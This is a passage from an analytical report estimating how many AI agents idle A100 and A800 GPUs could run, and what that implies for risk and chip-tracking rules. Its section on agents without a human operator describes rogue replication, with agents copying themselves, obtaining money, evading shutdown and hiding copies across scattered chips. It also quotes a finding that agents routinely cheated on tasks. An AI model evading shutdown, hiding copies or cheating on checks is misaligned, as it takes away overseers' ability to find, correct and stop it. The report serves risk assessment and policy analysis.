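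A better method treats each input as log-normal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This suits quantities that get multiplied together and can't be negative. Multiplying the inputs means adding their logarithms, and the variances of independent quantities also add up. If the low and high values are the 5th and 95th percentiles, which is itself a judgement, they are 3.29 standard deviations apart:

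σ = ln(high / low) / 3.29

σ_total² = the sum of σ² over all inputs

90% range = central value divided and multiplied by e^(1.645 × σ_total)

For example, ln(27/3) is 2.197 for agents per chip, so σ is 0.668 and the variance is 0.446. The next table shows the same calculation for every input to the gpt-oss-120b estimate.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
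| Agents per chip | 3 | 9 | 27 | 0.446 | 58% |
| Time free of the owner's work | 10% | 27% | 50% | 0.239 | 31% |
| Chips sold | 1.31 million | 1.82 million | 2.41 million | 0.034 | 4% |
| Chips in large enough sites | 50% | 75% | 85% | 0.026 | 3% |
| Chips still working | 56% | 76% | 95% | 0.026 | 3% |
| Uptime | 95% | 97% | 99% | 0.0002 | under 0.1% |

The total variance is 0.77, which gives an overall margin of a factor of 4.2 in each direction. For V4 Pro, the margin on agents per chip is a factor of ten instead of three, so that input accounts for 86% of the variance and the overall margin rises to a factor of 12.

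| Model | Concurrent agents, 90% range | Output tokens per day, 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.6–10.5 million | 0.6–11 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.3–4.9 million | 0.6–11 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4,000–580,000 | 0.006–0.9 trillion |

These ranges may be somewhat too high because the central values of several inputs are closer to the high end of their ranges than a log-normal distribution implies. If each central value were the geometric mean of the input's low and high values, all the results would fall by about a third, and the central figure for gpt-oss-120b would be 1.7 million.

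This matters more for a single operator, whose usable share ranges from 0.1% to 2%, with a central value of 1%. The geometric mean of those limits is 0.45%, and using that as the centre instead of 1% gives a 90% range of about 8,000 to 370,000 agents on gpt-oss-120b.

The number of chips adds little to the uncertainty. Knowing exactly how many A100s and A800s still work would reduce the uncertainty factor for gpt-oss-120b only from 4.2 to 4.0. The largest source of uncertainty is the number of agents per A100, and a benchmark that measured it to within 20% would reduce the factor to 2.6. This uncertainty is also the easiest to reduce, because someone with one A100 server could run the benchmark in a few days.

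### Where the inputs depend on each other

Treating the usable share and the agents per chip as independent is a poor assumption for large models. V4 Pro runs only at sites that can link two full servers, and the quality of those links also affects how many agents each chip can serve. If few sites have good networks, both will be low. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, the factor for V4 Pro would rise from 12 to 17, and the range would widen to about 3,000 to 840,000 agents.

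The most likely dependence is a negative correlation between survival and free time, which narrows the range for smaller models. Strong demand for A100s gives owners a reason to keep them running, but it also leaves fewer of them idle. A correlation of −0.5 would lower the factor for gpt-oss-120b from 4.2 to 3.9.

The estimates for gpt-oss-120b and V4 Flash also both rely on imec's test of V4 Flash. If the server in that test was unusually badly configured, both estimates are too low. Their similar daily output is therefore not independent evidence that either is right.

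### Speed and context length

The speed target and context length change the result considerably, but they are not uncertainties in the same sense, because an operator chooses the speed target and can limit the length of contexts. The next table uses the same 276,000 full-time chips and the same efficiency of 0.2 used to calculate the 9 agents per chip.

| gpt-oss-120b | Agents per chip | Concurrent agents | Output tokens per day |
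|---|---|---|---|
| 60 tokens/s, 60,000-token contexts | 5 | 1.4 million | 2.4 trillion |
| 20 tokens/s, 60,000-token contexts | 9 | 2.5 million | 2.6 trillion |
| 5 tokens/s, 60,000-token contexts | 30 | 8.3 million | 3.8 trillion |
| 20 tokens/s, 30,000-token contexts | 18 | 5.0 million | 5.2 trillion |

Lowering the speed target from 60 to 5 tokens per second multiplies the number of agents by six but raises output by only about 60%. In the third row, GPU memory is full, and each agent writes at about 6 tokens per second. Real servers may do worse, since output on imec's server collapsed when it had too many sessions.

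At a fixed speed, halving the length of every context doubles the number of agents and the output, because the server can read a fixed amount of cache per step.

### Two cross-checks

Epoch AI's model of world serving capacity provides a check on the gpt-oss-120b figure. The model assumes that servers read new input during decoding steps (chunked prefill), so reading adds almost no time as long as memory bandwidth is the bottleneck.

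At the calibrated values of 30% of peak bandwidth and a 5-millisecond delay per step, eight A100s can read about 220 GB in a 50-millisecond step. The weights of gpt-oss-120b take up 64 GB of that, and the rest is enough for a batch of 70, or about 14 agents per chip. The idle fleet would then run 3.9 million agents instead of 2.5 million. The higher figure is well within the 90% range.

Part of the gap comes from how the 0.2 efficiency was calculated. That figure is imec's measured output divided by the maximum for 64 sessions all writing at once, but some of those sessions were waiting for tools. If half were waiting, the true efficiency was 0.26, which also gives about 14 agents per chip. The central figure for gpt-oss-120b may therefore be too low by about a third. But Epoch AI found that its model overestimated throughput by a factor of five on average before calibration, which supports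 an efficiency of about 0.2.

Measurements of V4 Pro on newer chips can be scaled down to the A100. The table's B200 figures, 180 GB of memory and 8 TB/s of bandwidth, come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. The last column assumes 138,000 full-time chips in linked servers.

| Measured chip | Agents per measured chip | Scaled by | Agents per A100 | Total agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
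| H200 | 1.4 | Arithmetic and bandwidth | 0.2–0.6 | 28,000–83,000 |
| GB300 | 57.5 | Li's inference index | 0.7–1.4 | 97,000–193,000 |
| B200 | 25 | Bandwidth | 6 | 860,000 |
| GB300 | 57.5 | Memory size | 16 | 2.2 million |

The result from Li's index is about three times the central estimate. More than half of this gap, measured as a ratio, comes from the weak H200 result. That result may have been far from final, since Artificial Analysis reports that configurations for V4 Pro were improving almost daily. The rest is because the index compares the A100 with an H100, while the central estimate starts from an H200, which has more memory and bandwidth. Both results are within the factor-of-ten margin.

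Scaling by a single specification gives much higher numbers, which are probably wrong. An 80 GB A100 has 28% of a GB300's memory, but the number of agents depends on the memory left after loading the model. With V4 Pro on two A100 servers, about 17 GB per chip is left for caches. A rack of 72 GB300s holding one copy of the model has about 270 GB per chip left, so the A100 has 6% as much. That difference alone reduces the 16 agents to fewer than 4, and the A100's slower links and less developed software would reduce the number further.

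The ratio also depends on the workload. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) finds that agent workloads differ substantially in how much arithmetic they need relative to memory size and bandwidth, so an A100 could compare well with newer chips for one type of agent and badly for another.

### The older fleet's share of world capacity

The older fleet now makes up an estimated 1% of the world's AI computing capacity. The sales in Epoch AI's database add up to about 18 million H100-equivalents by late 2025, without subtracting retired chips. Li found that the world's 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year he examined, and another year of growth at that rate would bring the total to about 47 million. The 1.38 million working A100s and A800s have the capacity of 0.44 million H100s. The 3% upper limit given earlier used an older, lower world total.

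The older fleet's share of agent-serving capacity is smaller. By Li's index, the fleet equals 18,000 to 34,000 GB300s. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold 1.5 million GB300s and 1.9 million GB200s by the end of 2025. A GB200 has about 65% of a GB300's memory, so weighting by memory makes these sales equivalent to 2.7 million GB300s. At Li's 4.6-fold annual growth in agent-serving capacity, the total would reach around 12.6 million a year later.

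| Older fleet's share of world capacity | Late 2025 | Late 2026 | Time for share to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 8-bit arithmetic | 2.4% | 0.9% | 9 months |
| By agent-serving capacity | 0.7–1.2% | 0.1–0.3% | 5 months |

The second row is a rough estimate. It leaves out Google's and Amazon's chips and all Hopper GPUs, which overstates the older fleet's share, but it assumes that every GB200 and GB300 is in a 72-chip rack, which understates it. For a small model that fits easily on older chips, the share of memory bandwidth is a better guide. The older fleet has about 4% of the total bandwidth estimated earlier. Epoch AI finds that bandwidth is growing 4.1-fold a year.

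The gap is even wider for V4 Pro. If every working A100 and A800 ran it, they would support about 480,000 agents, roughly 1/4,000 of the 1.9 billion that Li and Bye calculated for chips made from 2025 through 2027.

Growth in arithmetic capacity has slowed a little. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, while Li's more recent figures show 2.6-fold growth. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At the current rate, the world takes about four days to add as much arithmetic capacity as the entire older fleet has.

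The older fleet's capacity changes far more slowly than its share. If owners retired a fifth of the remaining chips over the next year, the central estimate for gpt-oss-120b would fall from 2.5 million agents to 2.0 million. A 25% improvement in the software would offset the loss.

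## What do the figures imply about the risk of large-scale autonomous deployment?

The central estimate of 2.5 million agents assumes that somebody runs agents on every idle older chip. Nobody controls all those chips, so the risk depends on how many one operator could get and what it could do with them. The operator could be a state or company that hides what it is running, a criminal group, or a population of AI agents with no human in charge.

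The table shows how many agents could run on three shares of the 1.38 million working A100s and A800s, assuming that the chips run agents full time. The H100-equivalents are based on arithmetic speed, and the rent is $1.09 an hour, the cheapest provider's price for an 80 GB A100.

| Share of fleet | Chips | H100-equivalents | gpt-oss-120b agents | V4 Flash agents | V4 Pro agents | Rent per month |
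|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,380 | 440 | 12,400 | 5,800 | 480 | $1.1 million |
| 1% | 13,800 | 4,400 | 124,000 | 58,000 | 4,800 | $11 million |
| 10% | 138,000 | 44,000 | 1.24 million | 580,000 | 48,000 | $110 million |

The agent counts are still uncertain by a factor of three for the two smaller models and a factor of ten for V4 Pro. The rent in the last row is hypothetical, because nobody could rent 138,000 A100s without driving up the price.

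### A state or company that hides its agents

A state or large company would start with chips it already has. At the central survival rates, about 300,000 of the A100s and A800s that Chinese buyers received still work, which is 22% of the fleet. They belong to many owners, but a government could requisition them, so 10% of the fleet is a realistic share for a large state.

Agents would be easiest to hide in a known data centre, which already has power and staff and looks much the same from outside whether its chips serve customers or run agents. A secret site would be riskier. Intelligence services could probably find data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).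 One percent of the older fleet, or 13,800 A100s, is less than half that size by arithmetic speed. But it draws about as much power as 8,800 H100s, so it would be easier to find than its speed suggests.

It is less clear why a state would use older GPUs. At the rate Artificial Analysis measured for V4 Pro, a dozen racks of GB300s could run the same 48,000 agents as 138,000 A100s. Li's inference index shows a smaller gap between old and new chips, and by that measure it would take 25 to 47 racks. Anyone who can buy current chips would normally prefer them. The older fleet is more useful to a government that can't buy enough new chips, or that has agreed to let inspectors monitor the new ones.

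### Criminals

A criminal group would probably operate at 0.1% of the fleet or far below it. At $1.09 an hour per chip, an agent costs about $88 a month on gpt-oss-120b, $190 on V4 Flash and $2,300 on V4 Pro. A budget of $10,000 a month therefore pays for about 110 agents on the smallest model or four on the largest. (In practice, V4 Pro needs at least 16 linked chips, which cost $12,700 a month.)

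The relevant chips are those that small hosts rent out with little vetting and those sold second-hand. Both groups are hard to measure. Vast.ai's median price comes from only five hosts, so the rental market may be thin. Criminals could also break into other people's servers and avoid paying rent, though at a site with long queues, such as Princeton's, somebody may notice the missing capacity.

A criminal who runs an open model on a private server avoids dealing with a model provider that can look for abuse and close the account. A company that rents out bare GPUs may see only that the chips are busy. This is equally true of rented H100s and B200s, so older chips give criminals a somewhat cheaper way to do something they could do anyway. Criminals who buy second-hand chips also don't need a rental company.

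### Agents without a human operator

In 2024, METR published a threat model called rogue replication, in which AI agents copy themselves to new machines, obtain money to pay for more computing power and evade shutdown. METR set the threshold for concern at 10,000 H100-equivalents, but the authors disagreed about whether rogue agents would reach it.

By arithmetic speed, 10,000 H100-equivalents are 31,700 A100s, or 2.3% of the A100s and A800s that still work. These 31,700 GPUs could run about 285,000 agents on gpt-oss-120b or 11,000 on V4 Pro, and renting them would cost $25 million a month. The 2.3% share is slightly more than the 2% that seemed to be the most a single operator could gather. Agents spread over many accounts and stolen logins might get around that limit, but they would need about 11% of the fleet's idle capacity, much of which is behind university logins and company firewalls.

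Model size is another obstacle. An agent that runs on gpt-oss-120b can download a 65 GB copy of its weights wherever it finds a suitable chip, but one that runs on a company's unreleased model would have to steal the weights and then find enough memory to hold them. Companies mostly keep the sizes of such models secret. For comparison, the open model Kimi K3 would take up at least 1.4 TB at 4 bits per parameter, more than two full servers of 80 GB A100s can hold.

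METR's later *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether the agents that AI companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR's researchers access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The researchers concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against security measures.

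METR expected that robustness to increase substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. The assessment window closed in mid-March, so the finding doesn't cover models built since. The companies also had much control over the process. Any of them could withdraw without public notice before approving the release of its information, and they could redact non-public details, but they couldn't veto the report.

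Several research groups have also found that AI agents can copy themselves to other machines under favourable test conditions.

A large-scale autonomous deployment inside an AI company would not depend on old GPUs at first, because agents there already run on large numbers of newer chips. Older chips would matter later, as a place for the agents to survive once the company had noticed them. The number of separate hiding places would then matter more than the number of agents, because somebody would have to find every copy and delete it, or at least cut it off. With each copy on a full pair of servers, 0.1% of the fleet could hold 86 separate copies of V4 Pro. If all the chips are 80 GB versions, it could instead hold 1,380 copies of gpt-oss-120b, one on each chip.

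### From many agents to great harm

A large number of agents can still achieve very little. imec's V4 Flash agents solved 42% of their programming tasks. If a plan has five steps of that difficulty and nobody can tell whether a step has worked, only 1.3% of attempts will get all five right. Checking makes an enormous difference. If a test reveals each failure and the agent can try again, each step takes 2.4 attempts on average. (This assumes that a second attempt has the same chance as the first, which isn't true if the task is beyond the model.)

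Checks on the agents' work have to hold up even when the agents try to cheat. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* quotes METR's finding that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, often in elaborate ways. Those agents were some of the best models in existence. An operator with 100,000 unsupervised agents could end up with a lot of work that only looks finished.

Dividing the work is a separate problem, which Phil Trammell raised in his July 2026 report for Epoch AI. A standard formula in computing, Amdahl's law, shows how severe it can be. Suppose agents can share 99% of a project but have to do the remaining 1% in sequence. With n agents, the project then runs faster than with one agent by this factor:

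Speed-up = 1 / (0.01 + 0.99 / n)

| Agents | A100s running gpt-oss-120b | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 11 | 50 |
| 12,400 | 1,380 | 99.2 |
| 1.24 million | 138,000 | 99.99 |

The first 11 chips provide half of the possible gain, and going from 0.1% to 10% of the fleet adds less than 1%. Taking away most of an operator's chips would therefore hardly slow down a project like this. These figures are a reason to worry less about a million agents and more about a hundred. Real projects are messier, though, and the formula ignores the time agents spend coordinating.

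Some harms do divide easily into separate tasks, such as the conversations in a fraud campaign or the checks in a search for vulnerable servers. In the earlier example, each gpt-oss-120b agent writes about 1.05 million tokens a day. If a personalised scam email takes 2,000 tokens, including the model's reasoning, 16 A100s can generate about 75,000 emails a day, and 1% of the fleet can generate 65 million. Criminals would probably run out of working email accounts and ways to move the money long before that, so computing power would stop limiting them at quite a small scale.

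Other harms need only a few capable agents. A single agent could find a serious software flaw, and copying the attack afterwards takes almost no effort. The same applies to advice on building a biological weapon. For these harms, the capability of the best model that fits on the available chips matters far more than the number of copies. Models keep improving, as V4 Pro did between April and August 2026, so the same A100 server that could run only a mediocre agent in spring may run a capable one by autumn.

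Scattered ownership makes large deployments harder. Delta has 448 A100s, so an operator who wanted 1% of the fleet would need the equivalent of 31 such centres, and each seller or host might notice and report the operation. An operator using newer chips would avoid much of this difficulty. For V4 Pro, one to five racks of GB300s would do the same work as that 1%, and the operator would need only one provider.

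The agent totals are a reasonable guide to risk only for harms that divide into many separate tasks and aren't limited by something else first. They overstate what a large, closely coordinated project could gain from old chips. They also falsely reassure readers about harms that a few dozen capable agents could cause.

### What chip-tracking rules would cover

The main American proposal is the Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved by voice vote in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

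On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott agreed to attach the act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed, and that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The act was not yet law on 4 December. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, estimated a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the pending measures would pass (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

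The *Chip Security Act* does not exempt chips for being old. Its original text (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, 2025) defines the chips it covers by export classification, mainly 3A090, rather than by date of sale. Since October 2023, the main threshold for that classification has been a processing performance of 4,800, which the A100 and A800 exceed but the V100 does not. Whether the act's duty applies to a particular A100 depends on what happens to the chip after the deadline, which is one year after enactment. The table follows the June 2026 text from the House Rules Committee.

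| What happens to the A100 | Would the duty apply? |
|---|---|
| It stays where it is | No |
| Its owner resells it within the United States | No |
| Its owner ships it to another country | Yes |
| It changes hands within a foreign country | Yes |
| Its owner rents it to a remote user | Probably not |

An exported A100 would then need a "chip security mechanism", which doesn't have to be electronic. The March text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), allows periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site as one option, and the Commerce Department would choose which option to use. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that owners could move chips before a scheduled inspection and that a year is too long to wait.

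Audits may be the only practical way to track A100s. Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, can report where GPUs are, but it supports only Hopper and later generations, so it doesn't cover A100s. The cryptographic check that a GPU is genuine and unmodified works only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs to use Fleet Intelligence, but it hasn't given a start date. The service currently monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

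Even on new chips, a location check can't show who is using the chip or whether it is running agents. One method times signals between the chip and trusted servers. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that this method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. It can help to show that a chip has left Malaysia for China.

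A rule already in force deals with use more directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to close a gap through which restricted customers could use chips in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November and requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It also requires licences for shipments to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, with an exception for many American companies.

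This could affect a Chinese company that rents older chips abroad. It doesn't create a list of installed chips, and it isn't aimed at a criminal group in Europe or an agent with a stolen cloud account.

### One threshold, restated in agents

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues goes much further and would require governments to find every "covered chip cluster" within 120 days and bring it into a monitored facility. A cluster is covered if it exceeds 16 H100-equivalents in either arithmetic speed (15,824 TFLOPS at 16 bits) or memory (1,280 GB). Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, connected by fast links, or networked by their owner to work together.

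Fifty A100s stay under the limit on arithmetic speed, but only 16 of the 80 GB version stay under the limit on memory, so memory determines how many are allowed. The next table compares the number of agents each limit would allow with the scale METR considered concerning in 2024.

| Limit | A100s (80 GB) | gpt-oss-120b agents | V4 Flash agents | V4 Pro agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100-equivalents, speed or memory | 16 | 144 | 67 | 6 |
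| 16 H100-equivalents, speed only | 50 | 450 | 210 | 17 |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents, speed only | 31,700 | 285,000 | 133,000 | 11,000 |

Any law that counts H100-equivalents by arithmetic speed alone would favour old chips. Fifty A100s have the same arithmetic speed as 16 H100s, but nearly twice the memory bandwidth and three times the memory, which are what agents mostly need. Scher and colleagues added the memory limit to prevent people from secretly training a model across many small clusters, but it also removes most of this advantage for agents.

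V4 Pro needs two full servers, or sixteen A100s, so an owner of that many could run about six agents on one of the largest open models without monitoring. Kimi K3, at 1.4 TB or more, wouldn't fit under the limit.

The draft allows this because its main purpose is to prevent people from training more dangerous models. At realistic efficiency, 16 H100s would need two years to reach the amount of training the draft prohibits. Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using existing open models. They also warn that if a model could cause catastrophic harm merely by running, governments would have to control its use as well as training. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents wasn't designed for that case and would do little to help.

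A large deployment could also be spread across many small sites. About 860 sites with 16 A100s each would together hold 1% of the fleet and run 124,000 agents on gpt-oss-120b. The draft bans networking such sites to work together, but agents doing separate jobs hardly need a network. An inspector would have trouble proving that 860 servers following the same owner's instructions formed a single cluster.

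The limit would also have to fall over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. To maintain the same protection, the limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to drop to about five after one year and about two after two years. To avoid this, the draft would restrict research into better algorithms, which is a far more drastic measure than a chip register.

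### Should governments register old chips?

Supporters of chip tracking mostly talk about new exports. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, Dorsey (2026) argues that the United States doesn't know where its most strategically important chips go, and points to a demonstration of location checks on H100s. Scher and colleagues argue for including old chips. They accept that new chips will soon far outnumber existing ones, but argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not on the older fleet's share of world capacity, which is halving every few months. Ten thousand hidden A100s can do as much next year as they can now, and probably more, because the models will be better.

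They also argue that finding the chips has to come first. Inspectors can't check how an owner uses a chip if they don't know where it is, and an owner can avoid a software check by declining the update. Waiting makes the search harder, because owners keep reselling chips.

The critics have good arguments too. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do it. Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers could exploit location features built into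 chips. A paper register of old chips would avoid that problem, but a list of every cluster's address would be valuable to thieves and foreign intelligence services.

The effort required is a more serious objection to tracking old chips. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 10,000 chips are relatively easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Many A100s are in clusters of 100 or fewer, and their owners include university departments that don't want to hide anything. A government could spend most of its effort checking honest owners and still miss the few who lied. Meanwhile, criminals could rent newer chips.

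A register of large holdings seems worth its modest cost. Cloud companies and supercomputer centres already keep inventories, and the register would cover the deployments closest to the scale that concerns METR. Extending it to every pair of servers is much harder to justify, unless open models become so dangerous that six or a hundred agents are a serious threat. In that case, the register would also have to cover newer chips in small clusters, and perhaps powerful consumer GPUs.

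Even a limited register would have to account for scrapped hardware. The MIRI draft treats broken and surplus chips as working ones until officials certify their destruction, and bans reselling parts without permission. If large owners had to report disposals this way, governments would also learn how many A100s have left service.
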